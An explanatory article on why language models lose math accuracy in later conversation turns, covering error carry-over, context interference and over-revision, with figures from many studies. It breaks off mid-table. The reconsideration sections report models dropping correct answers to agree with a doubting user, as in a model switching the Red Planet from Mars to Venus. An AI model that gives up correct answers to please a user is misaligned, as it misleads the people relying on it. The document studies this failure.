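# Why language models get math problems wrong more often in the second turn of a conversation

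## What a second turn is and what the model reads when it answers

*Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (Jipei He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on a set of competition math problems. The model gave the right answer 60.83% of the time when each problem started a new conversation, and 30.00% of the time when the same problems came second, after a different one.

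A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers turn a language model into a chat model by training it further on text formatted as conversations. A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Most published math scores come from single-turn conversations, in which the user message contains a problem, the model replies with an answer, and a grader compares that answer with the reference answer.

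People often send a chat model a second message to ask a follow-up, question the answer, move on to the next exercise or supply a number they forgot. Measured accuracy on these second messages is often lower than the single-turn score, sometimes by a percentage point or two and sometimes by far more. (Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. Qwen3.5-4B fell by 30.83 points, which is about half of its original score.) The causes depend a good deal on what the second message asks for, but they all start with the text the model reads when it answers.

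### How a chat model handles a second message

Suppose a user asks a model, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many are left?" The trays hold 96 rolls, so 26 are left. The model replies with 26, and the user then sends another message.

The model keeps no record of the exchange, so with each new message, the software around it has to resupply the earlier messages and replies, called the history. A developer can include the history in every request by hand or let the service store it and add it automatically. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes both methods.

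Each chat model comes with a chat template, a formatting rule that turns the list of messages into a single sequence of text, with special tokens that mark who wrote what. In the baker example, the sequence contains the problem, the reply "26 rolls are left", and the new message, each between opening and closing markers. It ends with a marker that opens a new reply, and the model continues the text from there. Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates* that every chat model continues a sequence in this way, however it was trained. Without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ between models, even those built from the same base, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If a test joins the history and the new message carelessly, formatting errors alone can therefore lower second-turn accuracy.

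*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, gives a notation for this. The first message is q₁, the reply is r₁ and the second message is q₂. If q₂ is sent alone, the model draws its answer, r₂, from the distribution π(r₂ | q₂). In the conversation it draws from π(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂). The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the text before the answer differs. Because the model wrote r₁ itself, two runs with identical user messages can have different histories, and one may contain a mistake that the other lacks.

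At each new turn, the models that Jipei He and colleagues tested process the whole visible conversation again from the beginning. Commercial services often store intermediate results for the unchanged part to save time and money, but the model still uses the same earlier tokens, through attention, when it processes the new message. In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *kⱼ* of each token *j* up to that point, and gives token *j* a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where *d* is the number of entries in the query. The weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results and passes the total on. Information from the "26" can therefore reach a token in a question about the price of the rolls several lines later.

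The exponential in that formula is always above zero, so earlier text gets some weight even when the new question has no use for it. Jipei He and colleagues measured the share of attention that the tokens of a new, unrelated problem gave to the model's own earlier replies after three completed turns. In Qwen3-4B Instruct, which writes its reasoning into the visible reply, the share was about 39% in an early layer and 13% in a middle one. In Qwen3.5-4B, it ranged from 9.68% to 15.94% across the eight layers that use full attention. The other 24 layers carry earlier text forward by a different mechanism and have no such share. These shares are sizeable for text that has no bearing on the problem, but they only show what a layer draws on and don't measure whether the answer gets better or worse.

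The history is often much shorter than what the model wrote. Reasoning models write out long working before the visible answer, and many of them lose that working once the turn ends. The model card for Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, recommends keeping only the final part of each earlier reply in the history, and the model's chat template enforces this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which the visible text carries over but the reasoning tokens do not, except when the model calls outside tools partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's older models also drop the reasoning of earlier turns, but Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and the Fable models keep it by default.

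When the reasoning is removed from the conversation history, little of the model's response remains. In one experiment by Jipei He and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B answered a fourth competition problem after three others. The prompt, which contained the three earlier problems, the three earlier answers and the new problem, averaged 3,353 tokens. The response to the fourth problem averaged 53,498 tokens, nearly all of which would be missing from the prompt for a fifth turn. If the reasoning hit the length limit before the model reached an answer, the history held an empty reply. In the baker's case, when the user asks "Are you sure?", the model may see its earlier answer of 26 but not the multiplication that produced it.

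### Four kinds of second turn

The second message can stand in four different relations to the first, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Kind of second turn | Second message | Right answer | What to compare the score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent follow-up | "They sell for $2 each; how much do they bring in?" | $52 | The same question with the correct first result written into it, asked alone |
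| Reconsideration prompt | "Are you sure?" | 26 | The model's first answers to the same problems |
| New, unrelated problem | Any other complete problem | The answer to that problem | The same problem asked alone |
| Late fact | "Each tray holds 8," where the first message left out the tray size | 26 | The complete problem in one message |

A dependent follow-up needs the result of the first question, so a mistake in the first answer can make the second wrong too, which is called error carry-over. If the model said 36 rolls were left instead of 26, multiplying correctly by $2 gives $72, which the grader marks wrong. The follow-up makes no sense in a fresh conversation, so a fair comparison needs a rewritten question, such as "A baker has 26 rolls left and sells them for $2 each. How much do they bring in?" Rewriting also removes an ambiguity, since in the conversation a model could take "they"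 to be the 70 rolls already sold and answer $140.

"Are you sure?" gives a model no new evidence, so the model should keep a correct answer when asked. Changing it to a wrong one is over-revision. The useful measure here is the answer transition, the change in correctness between two answers to the same question, which can be correct to wrong, wrong to correct, or none. The total score hides many of these changes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, then is asked "Are you sure?" about each answer. If it changes 12 of the 90 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, its score falls by only 7 points, to 83.

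The comparison is cleanest when the second turn is a new, unrelated problem, because the question can be identical in both conditions. If the user moves on from the baker and asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours, the answer is 60 kilometres an hour, whatever came before. The no-history baseline is accuracy on the same question asked alone in a fresh conversation. If accuracy falls below that baseline by more than chance would explain, the drop is context interference, which means that earlier text lowers accuracy on a question that does not need it. Li and colleagues define multi-turn interaction as requiring that the model's behaviour depend on earlier turns, so they exclude collections of independent prompts. That is reasonable for a survey of dialogue tasks, but the fall from 60.83% to 30.00% suggests that behaviour can depend on earlier turns even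 when the questions do not.

When a needed fact arrives late, the first message has no numerical answer. Given "A baker makes 12 trays of rolls and sells 70. How many are left?", a model should ask how many rolls each tray holds or give an answer that leaves the number open. A model that assumes 10 rolls to a tray will say 50, and it may keep that assumption even after the user adds that each tray holds 8, an error called early commitment. Researchers build tests for this by sharding, which means splitting one complete problem into pieces that the user reveals one turn at a time. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading the same task over several turns lowered mean accuracy by 36.30 points across eight models and four domains, including math. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang et al., 2026) reports cases in sharded word problems where a detail the model invented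 in an early reply persisted through later turns and led to a wrong final answer.

### Why a lower score does not settle the matter

A model can score lower on the second turn than on the first even if the conversation did no harm. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, independently, and the second step uses the result of the first. It will get the second answer right about 81% of the time, whether the steps come in two turns or in one message.

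Sometimes the content of the added text lowers accuracy, whether or not it arrives in a separate turn. In some of the conversations in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, the user proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it. Accuracy fell by 5.55 points after an accepted change and by 8.06 after a rejected one. When a single message contained both the proposal and the decision, the losses were about the same size, at 5.74 and 7.52 points compared with a message that stated the resulting task directly.

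The mix of problems can also exaggerate the apparent effect of a wrong answer in the history. Jipei He and colleagues pooled later-turn answers from three models on three math benchmarks and sorted them by whether the first answer in the conversation was right. The models got 93.42% of later problems right after a right first answer and 60.35% after a wrong one, a gap of 33 points. On the same problems with no history, they scored 93.96% and 80.07%, so about 14 of the 33 points were present without any earlier conversation. The hardest benchmark accounts for roughly a third of the answers in the group with a wrong first answer and only about 3% in the other. That leaves about 19 points associated with the history, which a test without the no-history baseline would have overstated by nearly three quarters.

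Conversation history can also help. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 63.64% when the questions were asked alone to 75.25% in the second turn. So there is no general penalty to subtract from a single-turn score. Faults in automatic scoring can also raise or lower the measured scores.

Most of these objections don't undermine the opening comparison. Every problem appeared once in each position across the test conversations, so the 60.83% and 30.00% scores cover the same problems. The researchers also kept the sampling settings fixed. The comparison's weakness is that the test has only 30 problems with four sampled answers each, so a single answer moves the score by 0.83 points.

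### The math benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like the baker's, which researchers often split into shards. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition questions. AIME, the source of the opening example, is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year over two papers, with whole-number answers from 000 to 999 (LLM Stats, *AIME 2026*).

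Leading models have little room left to improve on any of the three tests in a single turn. GSM8K is the easiest, and they have long answered nearly all of it correctly. On MATH-500, even the two 4-billion-parameter models that Jipei He and colleagues tested score 95% and 96% alone. Vals AI no longer runs AIME on new models because scores have saturated; the final ranking in its *AIME*, from April 2026, has Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 98.13%. LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists a perfect score for GPT-5.2 Pro on that year's exam.

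Because these benchmarks are saturated, they show second-turn losses more easily than gains. A model that starts at 98% can barely improve when given a history but can drop a lot, whereas a small model at 60% can move visibly in both directions. A near-perfect single-turn score also doesn't guarantee a similar score over multiple turns. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition, but the losses in math were larger.

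## Follow-up questions that build on the first answer

In the baker example, a wrong count of the leftover rolls makes the answer about their price wrong too. This error carry-over lowers second-turn accuracy even in a model that handles conversation perfectly, so researchers have to estimate its size before attributing the drop to anything else.

### The size of error carry-over

Let *x* be the probability that the first answer is right. Let *p* be the probability that the second is right after a right first answer, and *q* the probability that it is right after a wrong one. Second-turn accuracy is then

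*xp* + (1 − *x*)*q*.

Suppose the model counts the rolls correctly in 90 of 100 baker conversations and then multiplies correctly in 81 of those. If it never recovers from a wrong count, *q* is 0 and the score is 81%. Since *p* and *x* are both 0.9 here, the formula reduces to *x*².

Now ask the rewritten question alone, with the 26 rolls stated in it, and call the accuracy *b*. The loss in the conversation is

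*b* − [*xp* + (1 − *x*)*q*] = *x*(*b* − *p*) + (1 − *x*)(*b* − *q*).

The term *x*(*b* − *p*) is the loss after right first answers, and it is zero if the conversation does no harm. The term (1 − *x*)(*b* − *q*) is the loss after wrong first answers, where carry-over happens. In the example, *b* is also 0.9, so the whole nine-point loss is carry-over. Because (1 − *x*)(*b* − *q*) cannot exceed 1 − *x*, a model that answers 98% of first questions correctly can lose at most two points to carry-over.

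The model can also get the second answer right after getting the first one wrong. When the user mentions the price, it may work out 12 × 8 − 70 again, notice the mistake and answer $52. If it did this often enough to make *q* equal to 0.6, the score in the example would be 87% instead of 81%.

Measured values of *q* outside math can be that high. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' medical questions, GPT-5 was wrong in 6.3% of turns that followed a correct turn and 38.6% of turns that followed a wrong one. Across five models, the error rate after a wrong turn was between 35% and 44%. Errors probably follow errors partly because some conversations are harder than others. A patient's next question often doesn't depend on the previous answer, so *q* should be lower in a chain of arithmetic, where each step does.

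Even when the second question doesn't use the wrong number, *q* may still be lower than *b*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less susceptible.

### MathChat's three-round test

In *MathChat*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared real second-turn scores with *x*². They had GPT-4 write two follow-up questions for each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, making three rounds in all. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, which GPT-4 and Claude then checked and revised. This process settled 92.4% of the problems, and the researchers wrote the follow-ups and solutions for the rest. They found no mistakes in a random sample of 50, though that result is still consistent with an error rate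 of almost 6%.

During the test, each model saw its own earlier replies, right or wrong. Liang and colleagues reported that scores fell by 20% to 50% in rounds two and three. They also reported that every math-tuned model scored below *x*² in round two while every general-purpose model scored above it, and concluded that math-tuned models are weaker at sustained reasoning in dialogue. The published scores support the claim about the math-tuned models, but not the claim that every general-purpose model scored above *x*².

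| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 1 squared (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General-purpose* | | | | |
| LLaMA2-chat | 15.09 | 2.28 | 11.67 | 8.12 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.06 | 10.28 | 20.40 | 13.70 |
| Gemma-it | 37.60 | 14.14 | 17.65 | 10.57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.68 | 55.77 | 55.26 | 45.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.62 | 89.53 | 76.36 | 73.41 |
| GPT-4o | 95.68 | 91.55 | 77.67 | 73.03 |
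| *Math-tuned* | | | | |
| MAmmoTH | 66.85 | 44.69 | 32.16 | 19.31 |
| MetaMath | 77.18 | 59.57 | 43.98 | 32.16 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 79.40 | 63.04 | 48.19 | 35.70 |
| WizardMath | 83.20 | 69.22 | 44.81 | 36.86 |
| InternLM2-Math | 83.80 | 70.22 | 40.20 | 28.64 |

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o fall 13 and 14 points below the square, and GPT-3.5-turbo falls half a point below it. Only the three general-purpose models with the lowest first-round scores score above it.

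A model with a low first-round score can easily exceed the square of that score in the second round, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves problem *i* with probability *xᵢ*, and the follow-up is equally hard. If *q* is 0, second-turn accuracy is the average of *xᵢ*², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of the *xᵢ*. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% in both rounds, although *x*² is 25%. LLaMA2-chat's 11.67% is therefore weak evidence about its skill at dialogue.

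Variation between problems and recovery from wrong first answers both push the second-turn score above *x*², so a score well below *x*² must mean that *p* is low. This could be because the follow-ups are harder, because some reference answers are wrong, or because the conversation itself makes the model less accurate.

Carry-over can explain at most about 4 of the 18 points GPT-4o lost between rounds one and two. The model got 4.32% of first questions wrong and scored 77.67% on the follow-ups. Even if it missed every follow-up after a wrong first answer, it must also have missed 18.8% of follow-ups after a right one. If it instead got every follow-up right after a wrong first answer, it must have missed 23.3% of follow-ups after a right one. Math-tuned models fall further below the square than GPT-4o does, which fits the idea that training on single questions contributes, but this comparison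 can't establish that cause.

Models probably make more mistakes in the second turn partly because the follow-up questions are harder. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write follow-ups that needed a deeper understanding of the original problem. The reference answers for the second round are about two thirds longer than those for the first, which could mean the questions are harder, but GPT-4 may also be wordier than the people who wrote GSM8K's solutions.

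Some follow-ups don't depend on the first answer. In the paper's sample conversation, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so the first answer is 3. The second question doubles the white fibre. Even if its first total was wrong, a model can use the original facts to add 2 blue and 2 white and get 4. The sample reply gives 6, even though the first answer was right. The third question needs no history, because it states that one robe takes 3 bolts and each further robe takes one more, then asks about three robes.

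Liang and colleagues also tried placing the whole dialogue inside a single question, in the style of the math-tuned models' training data. According to the paper's methods section, this did significantly better than the chat format on follow-ups, though the introduction describes no significant improvement. The scores above use the better format for each task, so unfamiliar chat markers alone don't explain the drops.

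Later models show the same pattern. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the follow-up test for ten versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on different math data. Scores ranged from 63.2% to 83.4% in the first round, 37.2% to 50.3% in the second and 28.3% to 43.4% in the third. Every version's second-round score was below the square of its first-round score, by 0.2 to 20.5 points. Even if no version ever got a follow-up right after a wrong first answer, each must have missed between 34% and 43% of follow-ups after a right one.

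The LEMMA version learned from wrong solutions that were cut off at the first mistake and followed by a correction. In round two it scored 49.4%, slightly below the 50.3% of a version trained on DART-Math data, although such training might be expected to help a model recover from its own wrong first answer. It had the best score in round three, by 3.3 points.

### Follow-ups asked only after a right answer

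Researchers can remove carry-over by dropping every conversation in which the first answer was wrong. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *From Next-Token to Mathematics*) did this with problems based on 44 skills from the American school curriculum up to eighth grade. A program generated each problem in symbolic form, a solver computed the answer, and GPT-4 turned the symbols into words. GPT-4 then translated the words back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answer changed. In a manual check, 97.7% of the remaining problems were faithful to their symbolic form.

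The program made follow-ups by changing the symbolic problem, so their reference answers also come from a solver. An incremental follow-up adds a fact, such as the baker baking two more trays. A counterfactual follow-up changes an existing fact, such as the baker having made 15 trays instead of 12. If a problem had both kinds, the model answered them in separate conversations that started from the same correct first answer.

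Gemma 2B had one of the largest drops. On adding and subtracting within 1,000, it got 93% of the initial problems right but only 26% once its follow-ups counted. On adding and subtracting fractions, Mixtral 8x22B fell from 69% to 18% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 73% to 22%. GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 90% to 61% on a similar skill.

However, a model gets credit in these scores only if it answers the initial problem and all of its follow-ups correctly, so the scores would fall even if the follow-ups were no harder. A model with a 90% chance on each of three questions would get all three right only 73% of the time if the chances were independent. GPT-4o's 61% means it answered both follow-ups correctly on about 68% of the problems it had first solved. If the two follow-ups were equally hard and independent, its accuracy on each would be about 82%, 8 points below its initial score rather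 than 29. Each published drop is also the model's largest among many skills, so chance inflates it somewhat.

Still, the mechanical effect can't account for the larger falls. Under the same assumptions, Gemma 2B would get only about 53% of individual follow-ups right, on a skill where it started at 93%. Mishra and colleagues also describe what went wrong with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that solved 57% of the problems on multiplying and dividing fractions, but only 8% once follow-ups were counted. When asked to multiply its correct result by a third fraction, it tended not to use that result, even though it was in the conversation history. Instead, it would write out the product of all three numerators and the product of all three denominators, then try to evaluate each in one go, which is a harder calculation.

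Keeping only the problems whose first question the model answered correctly favors problems it is good at, so *p* should be higher in this test than in a general one. This makes the low scores harder to dismiss.

### The same dependence in a single message

Unlike these tests, *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) measures *b*, the accuracy on the second question when the right input is written into it. It uses 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems in which the first answer supplies a number for the second problem. In one pair, the first answer is 6, the number of female unicorns in Scotland. In the second problem, Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter of the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's. With X = 6, Timothy's locker is 48 cubic inches.

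The researchers scored models on the first questions alone (S₁), on the second questions alone with the correct first answer filled in (S₂), and on the pairs. They compared the pair score with S₁ × S₂, which already accounts for the second question's difficulty. Most models scored below this product, and cheaper models fell much further short than expensive ones from the same family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but under 60% of these grade-school pairs.

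Many models missed the second question even after answering the first correctly, often because they overlooked a detail. In a control where the first problem was present but the second didn't depend on it, models did almost as well on the second as when it was asked alone, but they struggled when they had to use the first answer.

Both questions were in one message, so a break between turns can't have caused the drop in accuracy. Models would therefore still lose at least some accuracy on follow-ups that depend on the first answer if the user asked everything at once.

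Newer reasoning models also do worse on linked problems than their accuracy on single problems would predict. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links problems by defining a number in the second problem in terms of the first answer. If the first answer is 26 and the second problem originally used 30, the new version uses the first answer plus 4. A correct first answer therefore reproduces the original second problem, so its difficulty stays the same. R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 48.3% of the AIME 2024 problems alone, so it would be expected to solve 23.3% of pairs (the square of 48.3%) if success on one problem didn't affect success on the other. It solved 16.4%. On the easier AMC 2023 competition, it solved 90.2% of single problems and 48.8% of pairs, compared with an expected 81.4%.

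The accumulated chance of error over several problems sometimes explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy on chained problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of AIME 2024 problems alone and 69.2% of five-problem chains, close to the 72% or so expected if its chance of solving each problem stayed the same and was independent of the others. On AIME 2025, however, the same model fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, far below the 67% expected from the same calculation. Most mistakes occurred inside individual problems, and relatively few in computing the number that links one problem to the next. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems.

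*h1* (2025) makes a related argument about chains of grade-school problems. If errors are independent, a chain of *h* steps succeeds with probability *pʰ*, where *p* is the accuracy on a single step. The paper calls this estimate overly optimistic, because training on single problems may not teach a model to keep track of intermediate values.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a "composition gap", where models solved the steps but not the whole problem, in 33% to 48% of its problem families, depending on the model. A review attributed 22% to 29% of those cases to grading or formatting errors, which left 24% to 37% of families in the gap. The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B a plan and the correct answer to every step for 18 failures that an audit had judged genuine. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts per problem.

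Counterfactual follow-ups are also harder because the old number stays in the text. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* isolates this effect in math problems. The eight models averaged 92.8% accuracy when one message stated the changed problem directly, but 84.6% when the message gave the old number first and then replaced it. Every model lost accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 5 falling from 92.2% to 87.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 96.1% to 90.3%. In the baker's case, a model can get the follow-up wrong after a change from 12 trays to 15 because the 12 is still in the conversation, even if its first answer was right.

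### Longer chains of dependent turns

A wrong result can keep causing errors as long as later questions depend on it. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock levels and similar running totals. One turn might report a delivery of 40 crates, and the next might ask how many crates the warehouse now holds. Şenol matched the difficulty of the questions across turns, but with the full conversation history, accuracy still fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns.

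In a second condition, a solver replaced the history with a correct summary of the current totals before each question. This raised accuracy by 52 to 59 points for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Giving the model this summary is like asking the baker follow-up with the 26 rolls written in. But the summary also shortened the prompt and removed all the model's earlier replies, so we can't attribute the whole gain to stopping carry-over.

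## Requests to reconsider and the loss of correct answers

When asked "Are you sure?", a model may abandon a correct answer (over-revision), as it does with 26 in the baker example, or it may fix a wrong one. Its score rises if it fixes more answers than it abandons, and falls if it fixes fewer.

### The break-even condition

Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers. Let the loss rate *c* be the share of correct first answers that become wrong, and the repair rate *r* the share of wrong first answers that become correct. Accuracy after the request is then

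*A*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *A*)*r*.

Subtracting *A* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *A*)*r* − *Ac*. The two terms cancel when

*r*/*c* = *A*/(1 − *A*).

At 90% accuracy, the model has nine correct answers for each wrong one, so its score will fall unless it is at least nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to change a correct one to a wrong one. The required ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy and 49 at 98%.

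Suppose the model's first-turn accuracy *A* is 0.90, its chance *c* of changing a correct answer to a wrong one is 0.15, and its chance *r* of correcting a wrong answer is 0.30. Out of 100 problems, the model keeps 76.5 of its 90 correct answers on average and corrects 3 of its 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 79.5%. Accuracy falls by 10.5 points even though the model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to lose a correct one. A model can therefore have some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones and still do worse after reconsidering them.

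Random variation between attempts doesn't lower the average score by itself. Suppose the model ignores its first answer and solves problem *i* again, with the same probability *xᵢ* of success each time. It goes from correct to wrong with probability *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*) and from wrong to correct with probability (1 − *xᵢ*)*xᵢ*. These probabilities are equal, so the average score stays the same, however many individual answers change.

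If the user keeps asking and the two rates stay constant, the formula applies again at every turn. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of being right next time depends only on whether the current answer is right. Accuracy settles where losses and repairs balance, at

*r*/(*r* + *c*).

In the example, this long-run accuracy is 66.7%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 79.5%, 73.7%, 70.5% and so on, with each request closing 45% (*c* + *r*) of the remaining gap. The starting accuracy affects the size of the drop but not the long-run accuracy.

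### Two causes of lost answers

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may change a correct answer because it finds a fault that isn't there. For instance, when checking 12 × 8 − 70 = 26, it might wrongly decide that the 70 rolls were the ones left over. It may also change its answer to agree with the user, taking the question as a hint that 26 is wrong. The model's explanation may not show which of these happened, because a model that is yielding to the user can still write out a supposed fault to justify the change.

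*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) similarly distinguishes "self-doubt", where simple questioning makes a model drop a correct answer, from "social conformity", where it defers to a supposed consensus or authority. In one example of conformity, Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after the user said most people disagreed.

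An experimenter could separate the causes by keeping the problems and first answers fixed and varying only the doubt. In a fresh conversation, the model would judge whether a proposed answer to a problem is correct. Nobody has expressed doubt there, so if the model rejects a correct answer, it has found an error that doesn't exist. In the original conversation, the user would ask "Are you sure?", state disagreement or propose a particular wrong number. None of these messages contains mathematical evidence, so if the model abandons more correct answers after stated disagreement, that would suggest it is yielding to the user. Adopting the proposed number far more often than it gives that number unprompted would suggest the same. Repeating the original question with no comment would show how much the answers vary without any expressed doubt.

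*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model can find fault with correct math even when it has no earlier answer to reconsider. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected most small sums phrased this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many. Deference to the user can't explain this, since a model trying to agree would more naturally say yes.

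### Review without a doubting user

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside information about whether it is right. Each model solved a problem, reviewed its solution for mistakes, and answered again using that review. Accuracy on GSM8K fell for all four models tested.

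| Model | First answer (%) | After one review (%) | After two reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems, but the other models answered only 200, so one problem moves their scores by half a percentage point. The wording of the review request made a large difference for Llama-2, which scored 43.5% after one review when asked to report any serious problems and 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain.

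Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Jie Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the use of reference answers to decide when to stop. If a program ends the review as soon as an answer is correct, the model can't replace it with a wrong one, so *c* is zero. With reference answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%, as it corrected about 35% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4's rose to 97.5%. Some of these corrections may be lucky second attempts, since retrying a problem already known to be wrong can't lower the score. Without reference answers, the models had to choose which answers to change, and they chose badly.

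Extra computation can still help when it is used for independent attempts. In the same paper, taking the most common of three separate answers raised the score of another version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%. One round of review also takes three model calls, but it lowered the score slightly.

*MatSciBench* (Junkai Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had five models without extended reasoning answer college-level materials science questions, look for issues in their solutions and revise them. The models changed 342 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer was lost, the main cause was a false criticism of a correct solution. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for 8.7%, and new calculation errors for 6.9%. The rest came from confused knowledge, invented constraints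 and mistakes in extracting the answer.

Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions but only 1.1 on hard ones. The break-even condition predicts this pattern, because a model has more correct answers to lose on easy questions and fewer wrong ones to fix. Each cause may account for a different share of the loss in mathematics. Rounding, for example, should matter less when most answers are whole numbers.

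No user doubted the answers in these tests, so the loss of correct answers is better explained by models finding errors that aren't there than by models yielding to a user. But a request to look for issues can itself suggest that there are some. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a revision prompt with an instruction to keep the original logic if the model found no errors in its critique step. This may prevent some needless changes, but it can't protect a correct answer once the model has reported an error that isn't there.

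### Users who seem to doubt

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, which tested how the user's wording affects these changes. A simulated user challenged each answer that ten models gave to questions from seven classification tasks, none of them in mathematics. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy.

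GPT-4 was among the steadier models, yet it changed 10.4% of its correct answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Its initial accuracy averaged 88.4%, so to maintain it, GPT-4 would have had to correct wrong answers at about 7.6 times the rate at which it lost correct ones. Even if every wrong answer it changed had become correct, the ratio would have been only 2.9. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

The models gave up more correct answers when the user expressed disagreement, which is good evidence that they yield to the user. They abandoned 24.8% of their correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 54.4% after "I don't think so, are you sure?", although the added words only state the user's opinion. They also changed more of their wrong answers, 68.9% instead of 36.4%, so the disagreement made them less stable in general. The average loss of accuracy rose from 8.1 to 22.9 percentage points. The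 loss was nearly the same, 22.8 points, when the user said that a teacher had called the answer wrong.

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, ran a similar comparison on 2,511 solvable math word problems. The user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model's specific answer was correct, or proposed 36, which was wrong for every problem. On average, GPT-4o scored 97% both before and after these follow-ups, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 97% and Phi-4 from 97% to 96%. But Mistral 7B fell from 85% to 40%, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 95% to 37%.

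The two large falls don't match other figures in the same paper. The DeepSeek model kept between 57% and 69% of its correct answers, depending on the follow-up, and Mistral kept between 63% and 92%. Those rates imply average second scores of about 60% for both models, even without counting wrong answers that they corrected. The loss is serious by either set of figures, but its size is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

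Simply yielding to the user doesn't seem to explain why the DeepSeek model lost correct answers. It kept 69.1% of them when the user proposed 36 but only 56.6% when the user just asked "Are you sure?", whereas a model that yields should lose more when the user names an alternative. Mistral clearly did yield, giving the answer 36 about 35 times as often when the user proposed it. Yet it kept 63.1% of its correct answers after the proposal and 63.8% after "Are you sure?", so the proposal seems to have affected which wrong answer it gave more than how often it gave one. Scoring may also have contributed to the losses, because the researchers graded the answer the model wrote in a box, and a reply that only confirmed the earlier answer in words might count as wrong.

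The stable models also kept most of their wrong answers. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers and more than 70% of its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected between 12% and 24% of its wrong answers and lost about 2% of its correct ones. At 98% accuracy, a model has 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so its correction rate must be 49 times its loss rate to keep the score steady. Claude's correction rate was at most about 14 times its loss rate, and its score fell by a point.

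Leading models from late 2025 differed much more on harder questions. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports how they responded when a user asked "Are you sure?" about 200 math and reasoning answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Correct at first | Lost | Repaired | Correct after | *r*/*c* | *r*/*c* needed to break even |
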